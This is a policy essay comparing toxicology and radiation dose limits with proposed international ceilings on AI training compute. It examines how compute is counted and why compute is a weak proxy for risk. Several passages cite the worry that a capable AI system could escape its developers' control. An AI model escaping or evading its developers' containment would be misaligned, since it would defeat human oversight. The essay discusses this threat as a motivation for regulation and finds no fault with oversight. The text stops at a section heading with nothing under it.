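# Dose limits as precedents for AI training-compute ceilings, and where they break down

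## How exposure limits are set and what a compute ceiling would limit

An exposure limit is the highest amount of a harmful agent that a person may legally receive. Governments set such limits for pesticides in food, solvents in factory air, contaminants in drinking water and ionising radiation, usually without knowing the exact amount at which harm begins. A compute ceiling is a similar proposed rule for artificial intelligence (AI) that would forbid anyone to train an AI model with more than a stated amount of computation. No country has adopted one, but several research and advocacy groups have drafted international agreements based on the idea, because they think a sufficiently capable AI system could escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe, and because inspectors can count computation.

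Drafters of compute ceilings have only recently had to set a defensible number while the science is incomplete. Toxicologists and radiation regulators have worked on the same problem for decades, and the two professions solved it differently.

### From an animal study to a legal limit

A toxicologist gives groups of rats different daily doses of a substance for up to two years and compares each group with rats that received none. Suppose the doses are 3, 10 and 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and only the 30-milligram group develops liver damage. Then 10 mg/kg a day is the no-observed-adverse-effect level, the highest tested dose without a detectable harmful effect. The regulator starts from this dose, called the point of departure, to calculate a limit.

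Harm might begin anywhere between 10 and 30 mg/kg, since nobody tested the doses in between. It might also begin below 10 mg/kg and go unobserved. If 10 mg/kg injures one rat in a hundred, a group of 50 rats still has about a 60% chance of showing no injury (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61). So a small study tends to produce a more permissive figure than a large one, even though its weaker evidence should call for more caution.

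Many regulators now prefer a benchmark dose for this reason. They fit a dose–response curve (the measured relation between the amount received and the frequency or severity of harm) to all the groups at once, and read off the dose that produces a preset extra risk, often 10%. With P(d) as the share of animals harmed at dose d, and P(0) as the share harmed without any dose, extra risk is

[P(d) − P(0)] / [1 − P(0)].

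If 4% of undosed rats have damaged livers, the benchmark dose is the one at which the curve reaches 13.6%. The regulator then takes a lower confidence limit on that dose as the point of departure. A small or noisy study has a wider confidence interval, which lowers the point of departure and makes the exposure limit stricter.

Next comes the division:

limit = point of departure ÷ (product of the uncertainty factors).

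An uncertainty factor is a number, often 10, by which regulators divide a dose to allow for one kind of ignorance. They divide by 10 because humans may be more sensitive than rats, and by 10 again because some humans are more sensitive than others. In the example, this reduces 10 mg/kg a day to 0.1 mg/kg a day, or 7 milligrams a day for a 70-kilogram adult. The tens are partly convention and partly a summary of evidence about how species and people differ. Regulators can add further factors when the study was too short, when important studies are missing, or when even the lowest tested dose did harm. Had the researchers in the example tested only 30 mg/kg, the regulator would have had to start from that harmful dose and divide by a third 10, giving 0.03 mg/kg a day. Limits are therefore lower when regulators know less, which restricts whoever wants to use the substance.

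The result is a daily allowance per person, which the US Environmental Protection Agency calls a reference dose. A regulator still has to convert it into a limit that an inspector can check. If drinking water may supply a fifth of the 7 milligrams, and an adult drinks two litres a day, the limit in water is 0.7 milligrams per litre. A person who takes in twice the allowance has used up part of the safety margin but will not necessarily fall ill.

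### Radiation: two kinds of harm, two kinds of limit

Large doses of radiation kill enough cells to burn skin, cloud the lens of the eye or shut down bone marrow. Each of these tissue effects appears only above a threshold dose and gets worse as the dose rises further. Regulators, like toxicologists, therefore try to keep people below the thresholds, and the law sets separate limits for the skin and the eye for this purpose.

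Cancer is different because a higher dose makes it more likely but not more severe. Regulators therefore treat it as a chance effect. The extra cancers are clear in people who received high doses, above all the survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan. At low doses, any extra cases are too few to detect against the ordinary cancer rate, so regulators rely on the linear no-threshold model (LNT), the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no dose free of risk.

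The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most countries follow, uses a fatal cancer risk of roughly 5% per sievert. The sievert is a unit of dose adjusted for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs it strikes. Under LNT, 20 millisieverts (mSv) adds about a one in 1,000 chance of fatal cancer, and 1 mSv adds about one in 20,000.

Under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, every dose carries some risk, so a limit reflects a judgement about how much risk is tolerable and for whom. The Commission recommends that workers receive no more than 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, and no more than 50 mSv in any single year. The long-standing American limit for workers is 50 mSv a year. Over five years, a worker could therefore receive up to 100 mSv under the international rule and 250 mSv under the American one. Both systems limit members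 of the public to 1 mSv a year from regulated sources.

Besides obeying the limit, employers must keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), taking cost into account. If a plant's workers receive 12 mSv a year and an inexpensive shield would cut that to 4, the plant violates ALARA even though it complies with the limit. ALARA makes sense if LNT is roughly right, because every millisievert avoided then reduces risk. In May 2025, the US president ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its reliance on both LNT and ALARA.

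### What counts as training compute

AI developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For language models, a common rule of thumb is to estimate training compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

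People easily confuse this total with speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. A slow cluster of chips can reach the same total as a fast one if it runs for longer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of AI far beyond human ability, calculates that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. MIRI says a run this long would be unprecedented and that someone might notice it.

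Drafters have not agreed on which computation counts toward the total. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a ceiling in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. In its appendixes, he counts every computation that could have changed the finished model, including data preparation and later fine-tuning. If the model was distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of a stronger model, he also counts the computation used to train the stronger model. He excludes computation used for trial models that a human judged and discarded.

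Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, chose a much narrower unit in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Developers now do much of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so a literal reading of that clause would leave most of a modern training run uncounted. A better-drafted clause would fix this, but treaty inspectors would still need a single definition for the numbers below to be comparable between countries.

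### Ceilings and triggers

A compute ceiling, or cap, forbids training above a stated amount of compute. A compute trigger imposes extra duties above a stated amount but leaves training legal. Writers on AI policy call both "thresholds", which can confuse readers here because toxicologists use the word for the dose at which harm to the body starts. That dose is a biological fact, whereas lawmakers choose a compute threshold.

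Miotti's draft treaty sets two compute thresholds. States would prohibit AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, which he calls the "Moratorium Threshold". Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers could proceed if they showed that they followed safeguards such as outside audits, information security and risk assessments. The prohibition covers deployment, transfer, possession and use as well as new training, so a government that ratified the text as written would have to withdraw models already on the market that are above the threshold.

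The compute thresholds in force today all trigger duties rather than cap training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, secure it and report serious incidents, though it may try to rebut the presumption. These duties have applied since August 2025. An amending law, the digital omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports changes only to other parts of the Act, namely later dates for high-risk systems and new bans on AI-generated intimate imagery.

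California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Since January 2026, it has required their developers to publish information about the models and report critical safety incidents. The largest of these developers must also publish a safety framework. An executive order of December 2025 directed the federal government to oppose state AI laws of this kind, but an order cannot by itself repeal a state statute; that would take Congress or the courts. An earlier federal order, issued by President Biden in 2023, required developers to report training above 10^26 FLOP, but his successor rescinded it.

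Neither trigger shows where a ceiling should be set. If 10^25 is a poor threshold for a reporting duty, some harmless developers report unnecessarily or some worrying ones don't report, whereas a misplaced ceiling either forbids useful systems or permits what it is meant to prevent. A reader of MIRI's online explanation of its 10^24 figure remarked that lawmakers had set the existing numbers "by political feasibility rather than safety analysis", and that 10^24 would face resistance because it is so far below anything regulators currently treat as frontier AI.

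### The proposed ceilings

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the figures from eight proposals for international control of AI. Four of the eight set a strict limit, above which the activity is prohibited: 10^24 FLOP in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in two. The list needs some correction when checked against the proposals themselves.

The lowest figure comes from MIRI's governance team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit new training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave existing models in use. MIRI's *Summary* of the same draft adds a separate ban on post-training (further training of a finished base model) above 10^23 FLOP, and reports that by 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with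 more than 10^25 FLOP.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) for the 10^25 figure. That paper argues for a limit enforced through chips and licences, but it mentions 10^25 only as an example of what "regulatory proposals often cite". It describes the figure as an initial ceiling that triggers "higher scrutiny" when a developer crosses it, which is a trigger by the distinction above, even though the paper calls it a ceiling. Koopmanschap worked on both papers and may well know what his co-authors had in mind, but the 2025 text does not commit to a number and proposes that an expert panel revise the limits regularly.

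In *How to not build AGI*, part of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre asks governments to impose a hard limit "starting at 10^27 FLOP", adjustable later, with reporting from 10^25 FLOP. He applies the limit to all the computation behind any output of an AI system, including training, and adds a speed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second. His appendixes class any model above either limit as prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap. The other 10^27 figure comes from *A Narrow Path*, a plan that Miotti and others published in 2025, two years after his draft treaty.

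| Proposal | Ceiling, in FLOP | Trigger below it, in FLOP | Basis for the ceiling figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, draft treaty of 2023 | 10^24 | 10^21 (safeguards) | Stated in the treaty text |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 (approval and monitoring) | Stated in the agreement |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None fixed (often listed as 10^25) | None fixed | Cited as an example, with scrutiny as the consequence |
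| Miotti and others, *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 (licensing) | As Koopmanschap and Barten report it |
| Aguirre, Keep the Future Human | 10^27 | 10^25 (reporting) | Stated in the essay and its appendixes |

The highest compute ceiling is a thousand times the lowest, while the two limits for radiation workers differ by a factor of 2.5. The 70-billion-parameter model described earlier, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would be a treaty violation under the lowest ceiling but would fall below Aguirre's reporting threshold.

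The contrast is a little unfair to the compute ceilings, which are drafts, while the dose limits are mature rules. Dose limits have also changed sharply. The US Environmental Protection Agency's reference dose for PFOA, an industrial chemical that persists in the body, fell by a factor of about 670, from 20 nanograms per kilogram a day in 2016 to 0.03 in 2024. But the agency had a new basis for the 2024 figure, studies of people. It is harder to say why Miotti's ceiling rose a thousandfold, from 10^24 to 10^27, between one proposal and the next, beyond the fact that the second was a different plan with different collaborators.

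The proposed ceilings also differ partly because their aims differ. Scher and colleagues want to keep new models below the level of today's best, so that nobody trains a dangerous one by accident. Aguirre wants his cap to stop a runaway to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. He concedes that a compute limit, "unless it is quite low", would probably not prevent systems powerful enough to disrupt society, and he proposes liability and licensing rules for those. Radiation regulators would likewise set different dose limits depending on whether they wanted to prevent burns or cancers. Agreeing on an aim would narrow the range of ceilings somewhat, but it would not by itself provide a way to derive one, because none of these proposals calculates its ceiling from a measured relation between training compute and harm.

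### Why the comparison attracts people

Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. Aguirre notes that 10^27 operations was more than had been used to train any system at the time of writing, and that a better understanding of how capability grows with compute might justify a higher or lower number. Al Ramiah and colleagues contrast AI with aviation, where engineers can estimate risk from a long record of known failures. They turn to compute because a regulator can measure it before a system exists, while tests of a finished model may miss dangers nobody thought to test for.

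Like toxicologists, the drafters must set a limit before they know where danger begins, and they would rather set it too low than too high. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake. Its ceiling sits somewhat below the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), two near-frontier models of 2025 that it does not consider dangerous in the relevant sense. Toxicologists also start from a level that seems to have done no serious harm and move down from it. If drinking-water standards can be legitimate without a precise threshold of harm, a ceiling on training might be too.

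The conclusion follows in one respect, since a regulator does not need to know the exact threshold to justify a limit. But the dose-limit method also has five requirements. First, the regulator must limit the harmful agent itself, measured at or close to the person it may harm. Second, there must be data connecting amounts of the agent to harm, so that the regulator can divide a point of departure by a safety factor or extend a dose-response line. Third, if the limit proves too high, people must be able to discover the error and lower the limit before the damage is total. Fourth, a given amount must keep causing the same harm over time, as a milligram of a solvent does to a liver. Fifth, the regulated parties must not be able to change how much harm a given amount causes. A power company can shield its workers or falsify its records, but it cannot change the cancer risk from a millisievert.

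## Compute is an input to AI development, not a measured dose of harm

A radiation dose limit restricts the direct cause of injury. Ionising radiation removes electrons from molecules in a cell, and if it breaks the cell's DNA, the cell may die or, years later, give rise to a cancer. Once a person has received a dose, whether it injures them depends only on how their body responds. By contrast, a data centre can perform 10^27 operations without hurting anyone, and any later harm depends on what the finished model can do, who gets hold of it and what stops them from misusing it.

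Defenders of compute ceilings know that compute doesn't measure harm directly, and they call it a proxy. Exposure limits use proxies too, so the comparison with dose limits could still hold if compute were about as good a proxy as the ones regulators already accept.

### Adding up unlike exposures

A single radiation limit has to cover gamma rays that pass through the whole body and radioactive dust that lodges in the lungs. *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* set out how the Commission (ICRP) converts both kinds of exposure into one number.

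The calculation starts with the absorbed dose, D, which is the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue. Its unit is the gray (Gy), one joule per kilogram. Equal energies do unequal harm, because an alpha particle releases its energy along a very short track and damages the cells there more densely than a gamma ray does. ICRP therefore multiplies the absorbed dose by a radiation weight, w_R, which is 1 for gamma rays, x-rays and electrons, 2 for protons and 20 for alpha particles. The result is the equivalent dose to that organ, in sieverts. Organs also differ in how readily they develop cancer, so ICRP multiplies each organ's equivalent dose by a tissue weight, w_T, and adds up the organs to get the effective dose, E:

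E = Σ_T w_T × (Σ_R w_R × D_T,R)

D_T,R is the absorbed dose in tissue T from radiation of type R. The tissue weights add up to 1. The lungs, stomach, colon, breasts and red bone marrow get 0.12 each, the liver and thyroid 0.04 each, and the skin and brain 0.01 each.

If one person's lungs absorb 1 mGy from alpha particles and another's absorb 1 mGy from gamma rays, the equivalent doses are 20 mSv and 1 mSv. Multiplying by 0.12, the tissue weighting factor for the lungs, gives effective doses of 2.4 mSv and 0.12 mSv. The alpha exposure exceeds the annual limit of 1 mSv for members of the public, while the gamma exposure is about an eighth of it. A person who received both would have an effective dose of 2.52 mSv. The doses can be added under the linear no-threshold model because each millisievert then carries the same risk, whatever its source.

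To get evidence for the radiation weights, biologists expose cells or animals to two kinds of radiation and find the doses that produce the same effect. If 20 mGy of gamma rays does as much harm as 1 mGy of alpha particles, then alpha particles are 20 times as effective. According to ICRP, the limited human data suggest a factor of about 10 to 20 for lung and liver cancer, and less for bone cancer and leukaemia. ICRP chose a weight of 20 for alpha particles by judgement. In 2007 it cut the weight for protons from 5 to 2 after reviewing the data. The tissue weights are averages over both sexes and all ages, and ICRP warns against using effective dose to work out one person's risk.

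Governments nonetheless use the same weights. The European Union's *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013) sets them in law at 20 for alpha particles and 1 for photons, and Japan's Ministry of the Environment gives the same figures in its public guide to radiation. Effective dose is a rough quantity, and the alpha weight may be wrong by a factor of two. The advantage of effective dose over compute is that researchers agree on what kind of experiment would reveal such an error.

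### From compute to harm

The chain from training compute to injury is longer:

compute → training loss → capability → access and intent → safeguards → harm

Training loss measures a model's errors in predicting its training data, so lower is better. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, the most detailed defence of compute thresholds, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) write that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because none of these correlations is perfect.

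A chain like this loses information quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the three correlations are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and that each quantity depends only on the one before it plus unrelated influences. The correlation between compute and risk is then their product, 0.43, so compute accounts for about 19% of the variation in risk. Nobody has measured the real correlations, and the last one can't be measured yet because nobody has a unit for risk.

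Compute is most closely related to loss. For a given kind of model, loss falls along a regular curve, called a scaling law, as developers use more compute. The curve shifts with the architecture (the arrangement of the model's parameters) and with the data. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, collected evidence that developers can use less compute by removing duplicates and poor text from the training data. She also pointed out that Falcon 180B, an open model with 180 billion parameters, does clearly worse on standard tests than Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion.

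That comparison somewhat exaggerates the point, because training compute depends on the number of tokens as well as parameters. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, and Meta trained the small Llama model on about 15 trillion. By the usual rule (six times parameters times tokens), Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama about 7.2 × 10^23. The better model therefore used about a fifth of the compute, a much smaller gap than the 22-fold difference in size suggests. This still contradicts a regulator's expectation that more compute means more capability, and a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have prohibited the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

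Loss predicts capability less well. A model's loss can fall smoothly while its score on a particular task stays flat and then jumps, partly because many tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. On a few tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, though Heim and Koessler note that further scaling sometimes restored the usual relation. Developers can also add capabilities after the main training run by training a model further to follow instructions or reason in steps, or by connecting it to a web browser, a code editor or a database. Hooker observes that users can now paste whole books into a model's input, so a model that learned little biology in training might still work from sensitive biological data that a user provides.

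A capability creates risk only in particular circumstances. A model that finds flaws in software helps criminals break into systems and helps the owners repair them, and which effect is larger depends on how fast the owners act. Two developers might use the same amount of compute to train identical models, but one keeps the model on its own servers and monitors its users while the other publishes the parameters for anyone to download. Hooker gives a similar example of two models with the same training FLOP, only one of which has had safety training. If anything, ranking these models by compute would make the safer one look slightly riskier, because safety training also adds operations.

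The catastrophe that worries most drafters of ceilings, an AI system escaping its developers' control, doesn't require a malicious user. The result depends on what the system tends to do when nobody is directing it and on whether the developer can contain it. Compute measures neither, although a more capable system would presumably be harder to contain.

### Which operations count, and for how much

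Radiation regulators can add alpha and gamma exposures because they have a weight for each. AI compute also comes in several kinds. Pre-training is the long first run in which a language model learns to predict text. Post-training includes fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards successful answers. Inference compute is what the finished model uses to produce each answer. Regulators and analysts have mostly added up some of these without weighting them and ignored the rest, and they disagree about which ones to ignore.

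| Rule or estimate | Pre-training | Post-training | Making synthetic data | Training a "teacher" model | Inference by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually not | No |
| US order of 2023 (rescinded) | Yes | Yes | No | Usually not | No |
| Heim and Koessler | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Epoch AI's own estimates | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Aguirre | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

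In 2024, Heim and Koessler gave sensible reasons for counting only pre-training compute. Researchers had fitted the scaling laws to pre-training compute, so those laws didn't cover a total that included fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the highest share they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was 14%. Many companies also fine-tune the same base model repeatedly, so someone would have to keep recalculating the total.

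A year later the second reason had weakened. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and policy writers from Google DeepMind, a developer subject to the rules, reported that pre-training had made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Compute for reasoning training had since grown about tenfold every three to five months, they found, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. They thought reasoning training might soon take up most of the total.

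Their main example compares two OpenAI models. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 50% on the hardest tier of a mathematics test called MATH. The model o1, which had extra training in reasoning, scored 77% and 95% at its "high" setting. Epoch AI estimated that this extra training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that using the same compute for more pre-training would have changed the scores very little. Total training compute would therefore probably have risen only slightly while the scores rose sharply.

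The example has two weaknesses. OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and Epoch calls this its best guess. The high setting also lets o1 spend longer on each answer, so some of the gain comes from inference rather than training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner comparison because researchers followed one model through its training. It scored 10% on a 2024 American mathematics competition before reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps. Those steps took about a fifth of the compute that DeepSeek had used to pre-train the base model.

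OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. In September, Epoch concluded that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model. This is an outside estimate, since OpenAI had published no total for either model. If it is right, a ceiling set between the two totals would have banned GPT-4.5 and permitted the more capable GPT-5.

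A researcher could try to assign weights to compute, as ICRP does to radiation, by borrowing the biologists' method: find how much extra pre-training would match the gain from some amount of post-training, and treat the ratio as the weight. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improvements can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If an improvement uses 1% of the pre-training compute and is worth a 5-fold increase, it adds the equivalent of four more pre-training runs, which gives a weight of 4 ÷ 0.01 = 400. A 20-fold gain from the same compute gives 1,900. If the improvement uses 14%, the two weights are about 29 and 136. These gains and compute shares come from different models, so the weights are too unreliable to use except as an illustration, but they range from 29 to 1,900, whereas the human estimates for alpha particles in the lung and liver range from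 10 to 20.

Better data would narrow that range, but I doubt it would produce a constant. The weight depends on which test defines the gain and on the base model, because reasoning training does little for a weak one. The weight may not even be finite. If no practical amount of further pre-training would have brought GPT-4o to 77% on the science questions, then no multiple of pre-training compute equals what o1 received. The methods also interact, and Epoch says researchers poorly understand how each contributes to capability, let alone how they combine. By contrast, ICRP looked for interactions between radiation and other harmful agents at low doses and found no firm evidence that would justify changing its risk estimates.

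Distillation, in which a larger "teacher" model is used to train a smaller "student", causes another accounting problem. DistilBERT, an early small language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Counting only the student's training compute greatly understates the student's capability. Adding the teacher's compute, as Aguirre proposes, avoids this but counts the full amount toward every student, including those that gained little from the teacher. Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model generated, can also require a lot of compute. For Microsoft's phi-4 it came to about 25% of the pre-training compute, though Epoch regards that model as an extreme case.

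Inference compute is harder still to include. Every existing regime that *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed bases its duties on training compute, and none attaches a duty to inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes an index that would combine them:

index = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

Here a and b are weights. In a plain sum, inference would barely affect the total. A model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train and 10^15 to answer a hard question would still total about 10^25. With logarithms and equal weights, a tenfold increase in inference offsets a tenfold cut in training. The paper calls the formula imperfect, and neither regulators nor researchers have agreed on values for a and b. They would also have to decide whether to count the inference behind one answer or behind all of them. A total over all users mostly measures popularity, and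 would rank a widely used recipe assistant above an obscure model that one person runs for a month on a single attack. A developer also can't report that total before training, because it depends on how much people later use the model.

### The argument over thresholds since 2024

Hooker's essay and Heim and Koessler's paper appeared within months of each other in 2024, soon after the United States and the EU adopted their triggers. Hooker concluded that such thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She objected that compute is weakly linked to capability and that lawmakers had not defined how to count it. Some models consist of several "expert" parts, only a few of which work on any given question, and no law stated whether developers should count them all. Many products also chain together several models, each perhaps below the threshold. Hooker added that a uniform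 threshold penalises models covering many languages, because they need more compute to perform equally well in each. Biological models need much less compute, and the 2023 US order set a separate trigger of 10^23 for them. One model exceeded that trigger sixfold but did not appear to present a decidedly different risk from its predecessors.

Heim and Koessler accepted much of this but replied that Hooker had misjudged the purpose of the thresholds, which they saw as a filter to pick out a few models for closer examination. Compute correlates with capability, they argued, and a developer can calculate it cheaply and estimate it before training starts. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. With a given set of methods, a developer who cuts compute to avoid the rule also gets a weaker model. Compute also tracks cost. By their estimate, a run of 10^25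 operations cost about $7 million in hardware time and one of 10^26 about $70 million, so the rule would not affect students and small firms.

The two sides disagree more about how accurate a filter needs to be than about compute. If crossing the threshold means filing a report and running some tests, the developer of a harmless model above it loses some time. Hooker's examples of large, mediocre models are of this kind, so they do little to weaken Heim and Koessler's case. Her examples of small, strong models weaken it more, because the filter is meant to catch dangerous models and would miss any below the threshold. Heim and Koessler admitted that some low-compute models could pose significant risks and proposed to deal with them partly through other laws.

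They also predicted that any weakening of the link between compute and risk would probably be gradual, and that post-training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. The o1 and R1-Zero results cast doubt on the first prediction within about a year. The second is harder to judge because there is no agreed standard for how much capability makes a generation.

By 2025, Epoch AI and its co-writers described compute as an increasingly unreliable proxy, but they still expected the developers who spent the most on compute to produce the most capable models, and they thought compute was useful for choosing which models to examine. The critics' case has grown stronger since, though mostly through additions to Hooker's list. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats her central claim and adds that fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of pre-training compute,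 so it may make little difference under a rule based on the original run. The defenders that *Beyond Training* discusses now want compute thresholds alongside capability tests and monitoring after release, and even the most detailed technical defence of the EU's threshold treats inference as an open problem. Hardly anyone in this literature still defends training compute as a sufficient measure of risk.

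### How much of the defence applies to a ceiling

Nearly all of that defence concerns triggers, but some of it applies equally well to a ceiling. A government that forbids training above 10^24 FLOP needs a quantity it can know before the run begins, and compute is one of very few such quantities. It also needs a figure that foreign inspectors can check without reading trade secrets, which matters more in a treaty between rivals than in a domestic reporting rule.

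The claim that compute tracks risk does not transfer as well to a ceiling. Heim and Koessler say that a cruder proxy should carry "less costly and less definitive requirements", and that a better one may carry heavier duties. A ceiling is a prohibition, which is about as definitive as a requirement can be. Heim and Koessler's scheme also corrects the compute filter's mistakes at a second stage, when the developer can drop the extra precautions if tests show that a model is harmless. Under a ceiling, a model above the limit is never trained, so it can't be tested.

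One of their analogies comes from toxicology. To assess risks to wildlife at a contaminated site, the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration of a chemical exceeds a screening level, and studies the site in detail only if it does. Exceeding the level shows that the site deserves attention, but not whether the chemical is causing harm. A compute trigger resembles a screening level quite closely. A compute ceiling, however, has to serve as an exposure limit, even though the evidence behind it is only the kind that supports a screening level.

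As an exception, they accept that a compute threshold may determine firm obligations if it is high enough to affect only a few well-resourced companies. This would favour Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP over MIRI's 10^24. In 2024, Heim and Koessler placed the range from 10^24 to 10^25 below the frontier and thought even a reporting trigger there would be very cautious.

Supporters of a ceiling can answer that a crude limit imposed early is better than a precise one imposed late. Al Ramiah and colleagues similarly defend compute as a "pragmatic, albeit indirect" proxy. A ceiling also doesn't have to rank models by danger, as long as nobody can build a catastrophic model with less than the permitted compute. A mediocre model above the line is no evidence against that condition, so Falcon's poor scores are irrelevant to this argument, although the ceiling would still burden Falcon's developers.

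This is weaker than requiring a good correlation, and I think it is the best way to state the case for a ceiling. But it makes the neglected kinds of compute much more important. A claim about the most that anyone could do with 10^24 FLOP of training has to hold for the best data, the best post-training, the best tools and the most inference an attacker could afford, and it has to keep holding as methods improve. Scaling laws cannot establish such a claim, because they describe an average relation between compute and capability.

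### Proxies in exposure rules

The most serious objection to this contrast is that inspectors rarely measure a dose in the body either. A factory inspector measures the concentration of a solvent in the air, but harm also depends on how long a worker stays in the room, how hard he breathes and whether he wears a mask. Even effective dose is calculated. According to ICRP, nobody can measure it directly, and a nuclear worker's badge records an estimate of the dose 10 millimetres below the surface of the body. If regulators can limit a concentration and assume the rest, perhaps they can do the same with compute.

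ICRP's derived air concentration, which limits radioactive material in workplace air, shows what the assumptions consist of. Suppose each becquerel of some dust (the amount in which one atom decays per second) delivers 10^-8 sieverts to a person who inhales it. ICRP publishes this figure, called the dose coefficient, for many radioactive substances. A worker then reaches the limit of 20 mSv after inhaling 0.02 ÷ 10^-8 = 2 million becquerels. The standard worker breathes 2,200 cubic metres of air in a working year, so the permitted concentration is 2,000,000 ÷ 2,200, or about 900 becquerels per cubic metre.

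Scientists have studied each factor in the conversion, from breathing rates to the fraction of dust that stays in the lungs and the time the body takes to clear it. The employer can also check the result by measuring radioactivity in a worker's urine or scanning the worker's whole body. Chemical limits often require even fewer steps, because toxicologists can have animals breathe known concentrations and observe the injuries, which links harm directly to the quantity that inspectors measure.

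Radiation dose is calculated partly by convention. ICRP fixes the values in its models for regulatory purposes, and treats 600 becquerels of radon per cubic metre of air at home as equal to 10 mSv a year, although real households differ. But the convention replaces a range of measured values with one agreed value. For compute, researchers have measured the first conversion, from FLOP to loss, for particular kinds of model, but have no agreed figures for the later conversions. Heim and Koessler considered a partial remedy called effective compute, which adjusts the total for improvements in training methods. They advised regulators not to use it because researchers had not settled which performance test to tie it to or when to run the test.

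The errors also tend to run in opposite directions. ICRP's measurable quantities are meant to give a conservative estimate under most conditions, and a worker who puts on a mask receives a smaller dose than estimated from the air sample. A compute count leaves out tools, longer inference and good post-training, which usually make a model more capable than its training compute alone would lead one to expect. Safeguards reduce the risk, but a user who downloads a model can often remove them.

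In radiation protection, the closest equivalent to training compute may be the activity of a stored source, measured in becquerels. A strong source behind lead hurts nobody, and neither does a large training run by itself. Regulators set activity thresholds that trigger further requirements, generally a licence and better security. To grade sources for this purpose, the International Atomic Energy Agency calculates how badly each could injure people if someone handled it without shielding. Regulators therefore still start from a dose and work back to an activity.

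## There are no dose–response data from which to place the ceiling

Regulators can work back from a dose to an activity because they have records of harm to animals and people who received measured doses. No such records exist for training compute because no training run has yet caused a catastrophe. The drafters of compute ceilings therefore have to set their figures by other means.

### The evidence behind exposure limits

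A toxicologist compares rats given a substance with a control group of the same strain, kept in the same conditions, that does not receive it. If 12 of 50 dosed rats and 2 of 50 controls develop liver damage, the toxicologist can attribute most of the difference to the substance and calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. *Regulatory History and Experimental Support of Uncertainty (Safety) Factors* (Dourson and Stara, 1983) includes this comparison with controls in its definition of the no-observed-adverse-effect level. By testing groups at several doses, the toxicologist can also measure how fast the harm grows with dose.

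Nobody can run that experiment on people with radiation, so regulators depend mainly on the Life Span Study. It follows about 120,000 people, of whom roughly 94,000 were in Hiroshima or Nagasaki when the bombs fell. Researchers have recorded deaths in the group since 1950 and cancers since 1958. They estimated each survivor's dose from the person's location and any shielding between them and the explosion. Survivors at the edges of the cities received almost no radiation, which makes them a natural control group for those nearer the centre.

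### Testing the factor of 100

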